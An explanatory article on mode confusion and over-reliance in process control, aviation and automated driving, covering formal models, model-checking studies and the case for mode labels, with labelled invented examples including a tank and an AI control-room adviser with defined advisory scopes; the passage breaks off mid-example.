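# Mode confusion and over-reliance in process control and automated driving, and what mode labels can do about it

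## What mode confusion is and how it leads to over-reliance

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a person believes an automated system is in, or the behaviour they expect from that mode, and the actual mode or behaviour. A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to inputs and which tasks it performs by itself. For example, a car slows down when the driver releases the accelerator, unless cruise control is on, in which case it holds its speed. A driver who is wrong about whether cruise control is on will misjudge what the car will do, even though the pedal works correctly.

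Mode confusion is a safety problem largely because it can produce over-reliance, which means leaving a task to an automated system that is not doing it or cannot do it well enough. A plant operator who believes a controller is regulating the level in a tank has no reason to regulate it by hand, so if the controller is in manual mode, nobody is regulating the level. Pilots, ships' officers and drivers of partly automated cars can end up in the same position.

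### Mode errors, from text editors to autopilots

A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would have been right in the mode the person believed the system was in but is wrong in its actual mode. The psychologist Donald Norman established the idea in the study of human error. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents of unintended action, about 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted them by the stage of the action at which the fault arose. The name "mode error" came from text editors of the time, in which the same keys entered text in one mode and gave commands in another. In one experimental editor, a user who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode deleted the entire manuscript and then lost the ability to undo the deletion.

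Norman classed mode errors as misreadings of the situation, in which a person carries out a reasonable intention properly but is wrong about what the situation is. Norman named aircraft autopilots and digital watches as devices whose displays and buttons change meaning with the mode. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in the second edition of *Behind Human Error*, treats a mode error as a joint breakdown in which the user loses track of the configuration and the device responds differently to the same input from one configuration to the next.

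Unlike a text editor, most industrial automation keeps acting without waiting for user input. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), extended the subject to supervisory control, in which a person chooses what the automation should do and then monitors it. They argued that adding modes makes automation more flexible but gives the supervisor more to know about the system and more to track, including which mode is active and what it is doing to the underlying process. Automation can also change mode without a direct command, for example when an aircraft reaches a target altitude. These indirect mode changes matter for over-reliance because a person can then make a mode error by doing nothing, without pressing a wrong button.

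Mode awareness, the opposite of mode confusion, means knowing which mode is active, what it does and what it leaves to the person. In *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, Andre and Degani (1997) add that a person with full mode awareness also knows what the system will do next. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, writes in *What driver-related obstacles are involved in self-driving cars?* that the driver should always know whether the driver or the vehicle is responsible for each part of the driving task.

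An automation surprise occurs when a system does something its user did not expect. Andre and Degani call the term common but ill-defined. A surprise is best treated as a symptom, which mode confusion can cause, but so can a failed sensor that nobody could have known about. Mode confusion can also last for hours without causing a surprise, and that is when over-reliance causes harm.

### Modes in a control loop and in a car

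A control loop in a process plant consists of a measurement, a controller and something the controller adjusts, usually a valve. One such loop might regulate the level in a tank. In automatic mode, the operator chooses a target level, the setpoint, and the controller moves the valve to keep the measured level close to it. In manual mode, the operator chooses the valve position, and the valve stays there whatever the level does. In cascade mode, a controller still makes the adjustments, but its setpoint comes from another controller instead of the operator. In a common arrangement, a level controller sends a setpoint to a flow controller, which moves the valve.

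If someone switches the flow controller from cascade to automatic, it will hold the flow at a fixed setpoint, as it should, while the level drifts. An operator who glances at the screen sees AUTO and may conclude that the level is under control. Engineers also often configure a loop to drop into manual when its measurement signal fails, which is an indirect mode change.

The usual scale for driving automation in cars, from the engineering society SAE International, has six levels, from 0 to 5. Levels 2 and 3 matter most here. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes them by what the driver must do. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but the driver must watch the road continuously and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, the car does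 all of the driving within its operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. The driver may do something else, but must take over when the car issues a takeover request.

The two levels can look alike from the driver's seat, since the car steers and keeps its distance at both. They differ in who watches the road, which the driver can't tell from how the car moves. Until recently, hand position was a clue, because drivers were expected to keep their hands on the wheel at Level 2. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out that Level 2 systems for hands-off driving are now on sale, and that one vehicle can offer several of these driving modes.

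An automation level can also lose one function and keep the rest. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes a test car whose Level 2 mode stopped lane keeping when it could not detect the lane markings but continued to control the speed. Feeling the car hold its speed gave a driver some evidence that the automation was on, but no evidence that it was still steering.

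### Believed and actual control

The outcome of any single task depends on whether the system is performing it and whether the person believes that it is. This gives four cases.

| | The system is performing the task | The system is not performing the task |
|---|---|---|
| **The person believes that the system is performing it** | Correct belief. The person supervises, and may still rely too much. | Mode confusion that leads to over-reliance. Nobody performs the task. |
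| **The person believes that they are performing it themselves** | Mode confusion that leads to a fight with the automation. Both act on the same thing. | Correct belief. Ordinary manual work. |

Only the upper right cell describes over-reliance through mode confusion. The lower left cell covers a different kind of accident, such as one that Andre and Degani say happened to Degani. On a rainy night, in slow traffic, he set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By then he had forgotten that the cruise control was still engaged, and the car had no indicator to remind him. He took his exit, lifted his foot and coasted down the ramp. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control took over again. The unexpected jolt made him lose control as the car sped into an intersection,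 which was luckily empty. He was not relying on the cruise control, because he believed that he alone was controlling the speed.

The difference matters for any remedy because someone working against the automation is engaged and gets feedback at once, usually as a surprise, while someone over-relying on it is disengaged and gets none until the process itself goes wrong.

The table applies to one task at a time, because a driver can be right about one task and wrong about another. When a car is at Level 2 but its driver believes it is at Level 3, the driver correctly believes that the car is steering but wrongly believes that the driver doesn't need to watch the road. For watching the road, the driver is therefore in the upper right cell.

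### How a wrong belief becomes an accident

Mode confusion starts when the mode changes without the person's knowledge, or when the person misreads it from the start. A colleague may put a controller in manual and not mention it. A driver may switch a mode off by accident; in the test car Kim and colleagues describe, stepping on the brake was enough to end Level 2. The automation may change mode by itself. Or the display may show the mode correctly, but in a corner of the screen that the person does not look at.

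The user's belief about the mode then stays the same. Such beliefs depend heavily on memory, and with some devices users have nothing else to go on. Andre and Degani give the example of a universal remote control. A viewer presses the "VCR" button to start a film, then presses "mute" when the telephone rings. Nothing happens, because mute works only in television mode. The remote has no display and its buttons do not stay down, so the viewer can tell which mode it is in only by remembering the last button pressed.

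The process often gives operators no sign that they are wrong about the mode. For example, a tank with equal inflow and outflow keeps a steady level in both manual and automatic. What happens can even seem to confirm a mistaken belief. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe a driver whose car slows down because of an incline. The driver attributes this to adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to the traffic ahead, and takes it as proof that the system has detected the traffic.

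Next, the person monitors the system less. This is sensible given what they believe, and it is often the whole reason for having the automation. A Level 3 car, for example, is meant to let the driver stop watching the road for part of the trip. But the display and the process are the only places where the mistake could show up, so a person who looks at them less often is less likely to notice it. This makes mode confusion worse than an equally large mistake that doesn't reduce monitoring.

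The operator or driver then leaves a task undone. At Level 2, this happens as soon as the driver stops monitoring, because monitoring is the driver's task. In a plant, the neglected task is separate from monitoring and may not need doing until conditions change. Norman's account of how people catch their own slips helps explain why the omission can go unnoticed. To catch a slip, people need a discrepancy between what they expect and what occurs. Norman found failures to act harder to detect because a missing action tends to produce much less discrepancy than a wrong one. The operator doesn't expect to do anything about the tank, so doing nothing doesn't seem wrong.

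The harm comes last, after a delay that depends on the process. A car that has stopped steering may leave its lane within seconds of reaching the next bend, while a large tank may take hours to overflow. A long delay gives the operator more time to correct the problem, but it also means that when the alarm sounds, they have to work out what is wrong with a control loop they have not thought about for hours.

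### An invented example: the tank

The numbers in this example are invented. A tank has a cross-sectional area of 10 m². Liquid flows in at 30 m³ per hour, and a level controller adjusts an outlet valve so that the same amount flows out. The level is at its setpoint of 2.0 m, and the tank overflows at 3.8 m. In the morning a technician switches the controller to manual to check the level sensor and forgets to switch it back. The operator believes the controller is in automatic.

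For hours nothing distinguishes the two modes. Inflow equals outflow, and the level reads 2.0 m. At 14:00 another unit in the plant raises the inflow to 42 m³ per hour. In automatic, the controller would open the valve until the outflow matched. In manual, the valve stays where it is, and if the outflow stays at 30 m³ per hour, the level rises at a rate of

(inflow − outflow) / area = (42 − 30) / 10 = 1.2 m per hour, or 2 cm per minute.

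The time to overflow is the remaining height divided by that rate:

(3.8 − 2.0) / 1.2 = 1.5 hours.

The tank overflows at 15:30. (In a real tank the higher level would push somewhat more liquid through the same valve opening and delay this a little.)

Whether the operator prevents the overflow depends on how often they check the level, which depends on which mode they think the loop is in. An operator who knows that it is in manual might check every 20 minutes, and would find the level at most 40 cm too high. One who thinks it is in automatic might check only every two hours. If the inflow is equally likely to change at any moment between two checks, the chance that the tank overflows before the next check is (120 − 90) / 120, or one in four.

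Checking the level does not guarantee that the operator will catch the problem in time either. At 14:30 the level reads 2.6 m, and an operator who believes that the controller is working can mistake this for a disturbance that it is still correcting, even if the screen shows the word MAN the whole time. A high-level alarm at 3.5 m would sound at 15:15 and leave 15 minutes to find the cause and open the valve.

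### Over-reliance by people who know the mode

Mode confusion is one of several causes of over-reliance. Suppose the same controller is in automatic this time and the operator knows it, but the outlet valve passes at most 36 m³ per hour when fully open. The controller opens the valve fully, but the level still rises at 0.6 m per hour and the tank overflows after three hours. A better mode display would not have prevented the overflow, because the operator already knew the mode but overestimated what the equipment could do.

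People can also know which mode is active and what it demands of them, and disregard those demands. Plum and Shi discuss a driver at Level 2 who picks up a phone to answer a text message from their spouse. The driver may believe the car is in a mode that does not need watching, or may know that it does need watching and put the message first. Plum and Shi call the second case misuse, a term they take from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). An observer who sees only the phone cannot tell which explanation is correct.

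Behaviour that looks correct is ambiguous too, because a driver who is wrong about the mode may still do the right thing by chance or because the interface nudges them into it. Plum and Shi draw the possibilities as a tree that starts with correct or incorrect understanding and ends with suitable or unsuitable behaviour, and mode confusion explains the unsuitable behaviour on only one path. They conclude that researchers should combine several measures before attributing a driver's behaviour to mode confusion. Accident investigators face the same difficulty, often with less evidence than laboratory researchers have.

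Drivers' attention also tires. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an on-road study of drivers using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S, describes the driver's duty to monitor as the largest single problem in how vehicle automation divides work between human and machine, because people are notoriously bad at monitoring for long periods. A driver whose attention drifts at Level 2 may still be able to name the mode correctly.

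### The narrow and the broad definition

Authors disagree about how broadly to define "mode confusion". Under the narrow definition, a person is mode-confused when they wrongly believe the system is in a particular mode. *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* uses this definition and distinguishes mode confusion from mode error, which is the action that follows from the mistaken belief.

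The broad definition adds role confusion, in which a person knows which mode is active but misjudges what it requires of them. Kim and colleagues give the narrow definition as the general one, then widen it for their own study. One of their examples is a driver who recognises that the car is at Level 2 but does not realise that Level 2 still requires constant supervision. Van der Ploeg and colleagues' definition is about as broad. It starts from any mismatch between a user's mental model of the system and reality, and they list three causes: a wrong perception of what the system is doing, wrong knowledge of how it works, and a wrong idea of what its workings mean for safety.

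The widest recent use of "mode confusion" is in *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which applies the term to drivers who misjudge what their car's automation can do. It also counts overlooking a mode entirely as mode confusion, so a driver can be mode-confused about a function they have never switched on.

A person may know which mode a machine is in but misunderstand what that mode does. For example, an operator may see that the flow controller is in automatic and think that this keeps the level steady. This case falls between the narrow and broad senses of mode confusion. It makes sense to count it as mode confusion, since the person mispredicts the machine just as someone who had the wrong mode in mind would. Role confusion is better treated separately, because a driver with role confusion may predict the car's steering and braking quite well and be mistaken only about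 their own duties.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues credit Monk's 1986 work with distinguishing general knowledge of a system's modes (Type 1 awareness) from knowledge of which mode is active now (Type 2). Narrow mode confusion is a failure of Type 2 awareness, while role confusion is roughly a failure of Type 1. Role confusion can persist from one trip to the next even if the driver never misreads the dashboard.

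The choice of definition affects how many accidents count as mode-confusion accidents. If a driver knows that Level 2 is on, believes it needs no watching and hits a stationary truck, the accident counts only under the broad definition. The choice also affects what a mode label, the word or symbol that shows which mode is active, would have to do. The name of the mode is enough to correct an operator who thinks a manual loop is in automatic. The driver at Level 2 already knows the name, and would need a label stating that watching the road is still the driver's job.

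## Formal models of how operator and machine come to disagree

A formal model of mode confusion describes a machine, and usually also the operator's idea of it, precisely enough to check by logic or by computer where the two disagree. Designers can do this before the system is built. In the simplest method, they model only the machine and look for features that tend to mislead people.

### Six design flaws

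The software safety researcher Nancy Leveson and colleagues identified six such features in 1997. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) lists them. Some of the examples below are invented.

- Ambiguous interfaces: the same display or input can mean two things. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, killing 87 people, after its crew apparently confused two descent modes. The display read "3.3", which meant 3,300 feet per minute. The crew wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet per minute.
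- Inconsistent behaviour: the same command has different effects in situations that look alike. Suppose that pressing AUTO makes most of a plant's controllers hold the present level, but makes one of them return to yesterday's setpoint.
- Indirect mode changes: for example, a control loop's drop into manual when its measurement signal fails.
- Lack of appropriate feedback: the machine gives no usable sign of its mode. The universal remote control with no display is an example.
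- Operator authority limits: the machine overrides or ignores a command. An interlock may keep a valve shut while the pressure is high, and an operator who has pressed OPEN may assume that the valve opened.
- Unintended side effects: a command changes something besides what the operator meant to change. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, give the example of a pilot who adjusts an aircraft's lateral guidance and thereby alters its vertical guidance.

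Several of these features have good reasons behind them. An interlock limits the operator's authority on purpose, and a controller that has lost its measurement has to do something. Pizziol and colleagues note that such features do not always cause trouble, and that earlier work found them hazardous in combination with poor feedback. A designer can therefore use a checklist to decide where to look. To determine whether a feature will mislead an operator, the designer also needs a description of what the operator expects.

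### A definition that compares the machine with the operator's expectations

Bredereke and Lankenau surveyed the literature on mode confusion and found no rigorous definition of it, so they wrote one. They describe the machine and the operator's mental model in the same way, by specifying which events can follow which, and reduce both descriptions to what matters for safety. They then translate the machine's behaviour into what the operator perceives, because an operator can only compare expectations with perceptions. They translate the mental model into what the operator would expect to perceive, given how they believe their senses work.

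The comparison uses a relation from computer science called failures refinement. A trace is a sequence of events that has happened so far. A failure is a pair made up of a trace and a set of events that may then be blocked. A process P refines a process S if

traces(P) ⊆ traces(S) and failures(P) ⊆ failures(S).

Mode confusion exists exactly when the machine, as the operator perceives it, does not refine the operator's mental model, meaning that it does something the model rules out or fails to do something the model requires. After dialling a number, for example, a caller expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone. Silence would violate the caller's model, and so would the caller's own phone starting to ring.

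The relation runs in one direction only. Other researchers who used automated tools required the two descriptions to be equivalent. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this stricter than necessary, because an operator may know less than the machine's full behaviour as long as they know that they don't know it. This seems right for everyday use, since nobody needs to understand a controller's internals to run a tank. But under this definition, an operator who expected that the machine might do anything could never be mode-confused, even though they could not run the plant. Bredereke and Lankenau partly acknowledge this problem when they warn that a mental model with many open possibilities can overload the operator who must track them.

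### Two state machines that part

In this invented example, a level controller switches to manual whenever its measurement signal fails, even briefly, and stays there until someone presses AUTO. The operator thinks a brief signal fault changes nothing, so the operator's model of how the controller handles faults has only one mode, while the controller has two. The controller and the operator's model both start in automatic.

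| Step | Event | Actual mode | Mode in the operator's model | What the valve does | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inflow rises | Automatic | Automatic | Opens further | Opens further |
| 2 | Signal fails for a second | Manual | Automatic | Stays put | Stays put |
| 3 | Inflow stays constant | Manual | Automatic | Stays put | Stays put |
| 4 | Inflow rises | Manual | Automatic | Stays put | Opens further |

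The controller and the operator's model diverge at step 2, but the valve's behavior doesn't show it until step 4. Bredereke and Lankenau illustrate the same delay with two abstract machines that diverge at the second input but produce different outputs only at the fourth. Under the definition, the controller has a failure that the operator's model lacks, because after the trace "inflow rises, valve opens, signal fails, inflow rises", the controller can block the event "valve opens".

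The definition has several parts, so mode confusion can arise in several ways. Bredereke and Lankenau distinguish four causes: wrong knowledge of the machine, a wrong idea of which parts of that knowledge matter for safety, failure to perceive an event, and faulty processing of a correct model, such as forgetting the current mode. The operator in the table has wrong knowledge of the machine. A colleague who knew about the drop into manual would have the same false belief after missing the one-second fault, or after seeing it and later forgetting it.

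### Searching every sequence of events

Four steps are easy to follow by hand, but a real autopilot has far too many combinations. In model checking, a program works through every state a described system can reach and tests whether a stated condition holds. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, ran a machine and a mental model side by side in such a program.

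His example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in simulators. One captain was climbing to 5,000 feet with "altitude capture" armed, a setting that makes the aircraft level off at a chosen altitude. Near that altitude the autopilot switched itself into a levelling-off mode, which disarmed the capture setting. When the captain adjusted the climb rate a tenth of a second later, the autopilot went back to an ordinary climb, with altitude capture no longer armed to stop it. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute and levelled off at about 5,500 after the captain noticed and intervened. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," but it had armed and then disarmed itself. The only sign that the autopilot was in this vulnerable state was a small window that had gone blank.

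Rushby's hypothetical pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The program searched for any sequence of events in which the pilot would believe capture was on while the autopilot was neither armed nor levelling off, or the reverse. Within 0.24 seconds it found one where the pilot arms capture, the aircraft nears the altitude, and the pilot then selects a climb rate.

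Repairing the design took several attempts. Leveson and a colleague had already found the problem by hand and proposed a fix. When Rushby added their fix to his model, the program detected a new disagreement: holding the current altitude would now cancel the capture setting. He reversed that part of the change, and the program then detected that pressing the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off would not stop it from doing so. One more change brought the machine and the pilot's mental model into agreement. Rushby had deliberately kept his version of the autopilot tiny and did not claim that it matched the real one.

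Rushby also tested something close to a mode label. He made the pilot forgetful by letting the program flip the pilot's belief at random, which produced many errors. When he added a light showing whether capture was armed and had the pilot read it before every action, the pilot's belief was correct after every action.

That result is weaker for over-reliance than it looks. Rushby required agreement only when the pilot acts, and he dismissed a disagreement that remained between one action and the next as unimportant because it could not make any action surprising. An operator who over-relies on a controller has no reason to press anything, so under Rushby's rule that operator never reads the light.

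### An adaptive cruise control standard

Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, applied model checking to the 2018 international standard for adaptive cruise control. Their model of the system has seven modes, including speed control (holding a set speed), following (keeping a distance from the car ahead) and hold (stopped behind a stopped car). Their list of design flaws has unpredictable mode changes where Bredereke and Lankenau's has ambiguous interfaces. They turned four of the flaws into logical rules, leaving out missing feedback and side effects. A program then listed every case in which the standard allows a system to break a rule.

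| Rule | Violations | Potentially dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| The current mode, the driver's input, the surroundings and all internal variables fix the next mode | 46 | 24 |
| The current mode, the driver's input, the surroundings and the visible speed fix the next mode | 38 | 12 |
| The current mode and the driver's input alone fix the next mode | 8 | 8 |
| The mode does not change unless the driver does something | 24 | 18 |
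| Total | 116 | 62 |

These rules are strict, since a system that never changed mode by itself could not switch from holding its speed to following a slower car, which is the point of adaptive cruise control. Many violations of the top rule are also gaps in the standard. For example, the standard lets the manufacturer decide whether the car starts in speed control or in following when a driver leaves standby. A driver who changes cars may therefore not know what to expect, even though any one model may well be predictable.

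To sort the violations by danger, Byrnes and Sturton simulated a confused driver in eight traffic situations. For example, a driver who believes the car is in following mode does nothing when the car ahead slows down, because he expects the system to brake, but the system doesn't brake if it is actually in speed control. The simulated driver realises the mistake and corrects it after 1.5 seconds. A violation counted as potentially dangerous if, from at least one starting condition, the confused driver crashed and an unconfused driver would not have. The test was severe, because the other cars started only 4.5 metres away, at speeds of up to 40 metres per second. The figure of 62 therefore shows where confusion could matter but is weak evidence of how often it would.

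### Probabilities for the driver's belief

A model that includes probabilities could in principle address how often operator and machine disagree. In *A Hidden Markov Framework to Capture Human–Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles*, Janssen, Boyle and colleagues propose one for drivers. It is a hidden Markov model, which describes a system that moves at random between states that an observer cannot see directly, each of which produces visible signs with certain probabilities. In this model, the hidden states are the car's modes, and the signs are the driver's beliefs.

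Two sets of probabilities define the model. A car in mode i will be in mode j at the next step with probability aᵢⱼ, and while the car is in mode i, its driver believes it is in mode k with probability bᵢₖ. For each mode i, the aᵢⱼ add up to 1, as do the bᵢₖ. Suppose a car spends 20% of its time in adaptive cruise control without automatic steering, and that in this mode its driver believes 5% of the time that it is also steering. The driver then holds that false belief for 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%, of all driving time. Janssen and colleagues call this kind of error a miss. They call the opposite error, in which the driver prepares for a task that the car is already doing, a false alarm.

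Janssen and colleagues illustrate the model with a Tesla Model S. Pulling a lever once turns on adaptive cruise control, and pulling it twice in quick succession adds automatic steering. If the car registers only one of two pulls, the driver may sit back while nobody steers. A driver who turns the wheel to take over can wrongly think all the automation is off, because this switches off automatic steering but leaves cruise control on. The car is in the same technical mode in both cases, but the driver's likely beliefs differ, so they split adaptive cruise control into three states according to how the driver got there.

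The split is needed because each belief in a standard hidden Markov model depends only on the current state, as if the driver formed it afresh at every moment. A real driver's false beliefs persist, so any calculation of how a label gradually weakens them has to account for that persistence.

### An invented calculation: glances at a label

Take the driver whose second pull did not register. The driver is certain that the car is steering, while a symbol on the dashboard shows that it is not. Let q be the chance that a single glance at the dashboard corrects the belief. If every glance has the same chance, independently of the others, the probability that the false belief survives n glances is

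P(n) = (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each glance at the label has probability q = 0.3 of correcting the operator's false belief, the belief survives one glance with probability 0.7 and three glances with probability 0.7³, or about 0.34. It takes nine glances to bring that probability below 5%. With a more noticeable label, for which q = 0.6, it takes four.

Now suppose that a share m of drivers misunderstand the symbol and take it to mean that the steering is on. More glances do not help them, and the formula becomes

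P(n) = m + (1 − m)(1 − q)ⁿ.

| Glances | q = 0.3, everyone understands the label | q = 0.6, everyone understands the label | q = 0.6, one driver in five misunderstands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 52% |
| 3 | 34% | 6% | 25% |
| 5 | 17% | 1% | 21% |
| 10 | 3% | less than 0.1% | 20% |

In the last column, the probability never falls below 20%, however bright the symbol is. After about three glances, explaining the symbol better would help more than making it more visible.

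The number of glances also depends on the belief itself. If the next bend is 30 seconds away, a driver who checks the dashboard every 10 seconds gets three glances, and with q = 0.3 still holds the false belief at the bend 34% of the time. A driver who trusts the car to steer and checks every 30 seconds gets one glance, and still holds it 70% of the time. These figures probably overstate how well the label works, because glances are unlikely to be independent. Someone who has overlooked a symbol five times may never look at that part of the dashboard. The values of q here are made up, but experiments on mode displays give measured ones.

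### Which flaws a label can repair

Byrnes and Sturton traced the violations they found to seven ambiguities in the standard and recommended a remedy for each. They left three for the interface to resolve: a car leaving hold when a timer runs out, a car entering its error mode, and a car switching between following and speed control. In all three, the mode changes and the driver may not know it, so a clear label helps by showing the change. For the other four, they recommended changing the standard itself, for example by adding a rule for what happens when the driver presses cancel just as the car ahead slows down. These four are linked to 54 potentially dangerous violations and the three interface ambiguities to 18, though some violations were apparently counted under more than one ambiguity.

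The same division appears in Bredereke and Lankenau's analysis of a motorised wheelchair that steers around obstacles by itself. In a curve, the back of the chair swings outwards and can come close to an obstacle behind the user's head. The chair then changes course for no reason that the user can see. They write that a light that is on during obstacle avoidance resolves this. Model checking also showed that the user wrongly believed the wheels returned to straight ahead whenever the chair stopped. This mattered for safety, because a user who doesn't know that the chair can turn its wheels while stationary may not be able to steer sharply enough to clear an obstacle. The remedy was to correct what the user believed about the wheels. Naming the mode would not have helped, because the user already knew that the chair had stopped.

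A label can therefore supply missing feedback and reveal indirect mode changes. It can also resolve an ambiguous display if it distinguishes the two meanings, as a unit beside the "3.3" would have done. It helps only partly with authority limits and side effects. A message can tell the operator that the valve stayed shut, but the operator still can't open it. A label can't fix inconsistent behaviour, because a correct mode name is little use when the same command in the same mode has different results. It also can't correct a wrong idea of what a mode does. An operator can read AUTO correctly on the flow controller and still wrongly conclude that the level is safe.

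### What the models leave open about frequency

A model checker can show that a sequence of events is possible, but its output does not distinguish a sequence that occurs on every flight from one that occurs once in a million flights. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, describe formal analysis as producing proofs that hold across everything in the model. The proofs do not cover anything the modeller leaves out. Rushby acknowledges that his method misses errors that arise when operators recall the wrong mental model or have too much to attend to. Bredereke and Lankenau showed that no further confusions remained in their repaired wheelchair, but only for the mental model of one user, Lankenau himself. The hidden Markov model can represent how often events occur, but Janssen and colleagues had no measured probabilities to put in it.

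Pizziol and colleagues tested a formal model's predictions on ten light-aircraft pilots. They built an autopilot, used the model to find three automatic mode changes that could leave a pilot with a false belief, and put each pilot through all three in a simulator. The pilots knew the experiment was about these situations and had practised them.

In one conflict, air traffic control told the pilot to level off below another aircraft, but the autopilot began to climb because the speed was close to the limit. The display showed the climb rate in red. Of the nine pilots who faced this conflict, eight climbed past their assigned altitude. All eight said afterwards that they had not noticed, although the researchers recorded one of them as having detected the problem. When the autopilot disconnected itself later in the flight, all ten pilots noticed and seven recovered in time. In the last conflict,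 the autopilot levelled off during a descent. Eight of nine pilots noticed, but only one solved the problem, and most believed that the autopilot had failed.

The formal model had put all three mode changes in the same class. The pilots' workload differed from one change to the next, and every pilot experienced the changes in the same order, so the experiment cannot show why the results were so different.

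## The case for labelled modes with a defined advisory scope

The argument for mode labels is that people will over-rely less if every mode has a clear label and a defined advisory scope. An advisory scope is the set of stated limits within which a system only informs or recommends, leaving a person to decide and act. Software that suggests a valve position and waits is within its advisory scope, but it leaves that scope if it moves the valve itself.

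### Four premises and the evidence each one needs

The argument depends on four premises:

1. People over-rely because they do not know which mode is active or what it requires of them. Accident reports bear on this if the investigators established what the person believed, and accident counts show how common it is.
2. A label that people notice corrects the belief. Experimenters can test this by changing the display, recording where people look and asking them which mode they think is active.
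3. A label that gives the scope also gives people their duty. This calls for a comparison between a label with only the mode's name and one that adds the duty. Surveys can show whether ordinary users understand either.
4. A corrected belief changes behaviour. Researchers have to measure belief and behaviour in the same people, in a simulator or at work.

Accident reports can help establish the first premise only if we also know how often people are confused about the mode when nothing goes wrong. If one driver in ten has the wrong mode in mind both in crashes and on uneventful trips, confusion does not explain the crashes.

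People can miss a label because their task requires them to look elsewhere. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, reviewed the displays of Level 2 cars then on sale. In two of them, a steering-wheel symbol turned from green to grey when the steering assistance was on but not working properly. A driver who was watching the road, as Level 2 requires, would have seen the change only by chance. Carsten and Martens want a sound as well whenever the automation drops out. Some of the cars made a sound, some changed only the symbol, and some made a sound only if the driver's hands were off the wheel.

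People may also stop paying attention even when they know it is their duty. Carsten and Martens quote the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. They add that drivers tend to take hands-off steering as a sign that they need not watch the road. In an earlier simulator experiment by Carsten, drivers who had already tried hands-off steering chose to watch a video for 43% of their motorway time while the car steered and kept its distance. The experimenters had permitted such activities but not encouraged them.

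An invented calculation shows how the premises combine. Let *a* be the share of over-reliance cases in which the person is wrong about the active mode, and *b* the share in which they know the mode but are wrong about their duty. Let *n* be the chance that they notice the label in time, *u* the chance that its wording corrects a wrong idea of the duty, and *c* the chance that a corrected belief changes what they do. If these chances are independent, the share of cases that the label prevents is

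n × c × (a + u × b).

If a = 0.2, b = 0.3, n = 0.6, u = 0.5 and c = 0.8, a label with only the mode's name prevents 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 10% of cases, because it doesn't help people who are wrong about their duty. Adding the duty to the label raises the share to 0.6 × 0.8 × (0.2 + 0.15), or about 17%. A perfect label, with n, u and c all equal to 1, would prevent 50%, because in the other half of cases the person knew the mode and the duty and over-relied anyway.

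### What a full label must convey

A full label conveys five things:

- the active mode
- what the system does in that mode
- what it only recommends
- what the person must do
- what will end the mode

The label should include what the system does because an operator who sees only AUTO on a flow controller may conclude that the tank's level is safe. "AUTO: holding flow at 30 m³ per hour, not controlling level" would correct that inference. The fourth item, the duty, addresses role confusion. The last item prepares people for indirect mode changes, since a driver who knows that the steering stops when the lane markings fade has a reason to watch for faded markings.

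The third item matters most for systems that give advice. Without it, an operator who sees a recommendation can't tell whether the software is proposing a change or is about to make one.

Carsten and Martens reached a similar list by asking what a driver must know: whether the car is controlling its speed, whether it is also steering, whether either function is switching off, whether the driver may look away or even sleep, and whether the car will give a warning in time. They also include whether the car can perform particular manoeuvres, such as overtaking or crossing a roundabout. They reject the SAE level as a label because the number is too coarse and doesn't show which functions are operating. They argue that a driver would understand "can change lanes" but could not be expected to work out what Level 2 or Level 3 means in everyday traffic.

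Five items are a lot for a dashboard, and Carsten and Martens warn against overloading drivers with constantly changing status displays. They want drivers to be able to tell at a glance whether a function is on. A reasonable compromise is to keep the mode's name and the person's duty always in view, and to show the rest when the mode changes or when someone asks for it. Carsten and Martens also suggest changing the whole look of the display depending on whether the driver shares control, only monitors, or has no task. A driver could then recognise the duty without reading anything.

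### An invented example: an AI adviser in a control room

The tank from the earlier examples now has an AI adviser, software that monitors the process and works out how to respond to disturbances. As before, the level starts at 2.0 m and the tank overflows at 3.8 m. The level controller is in automatic, but the outlet valve passes at most 36 m³ per hour. The adviser has three modes.

| | Advise | Act after approval | Act alone |
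|---|---|---|---|
| **Active mode** | ADVISE | APPROVAL | ALONE |
| **What the adviser does** | Watches the tank and changes nothing | Makes a change after the operator approves it | Changes the inflow by up to 10 m³ per hour |
| **What it only recommends** | Every change | Starting or stopping pumps | Larger changes, and starting or stopping pumps |
| **What the operator must do** | Read each recommendation and make the change by hand | Approve or reject each proposal within 15 minutes, or it lapses | Review the changes every half hour and handle anything beyond the limit |
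| **What will end the mode** | The operator selects another mode | The level signal fails, and the adviser drops to ADVISE | The level signal fails, and the adviser drops to ADVISE |

The adviser starts the day in ALONE mode. At 13:50 the level signal fails for a second, and the adviser drops to ADVISE. At 14:00 the inflow rises to 42 m³ per hour. The level controller opens the valve fully, but the level still rises by 0.6 m per hour. The adviser correctly recommends on screen that the inflow be reduced by 8 m³ per hour.

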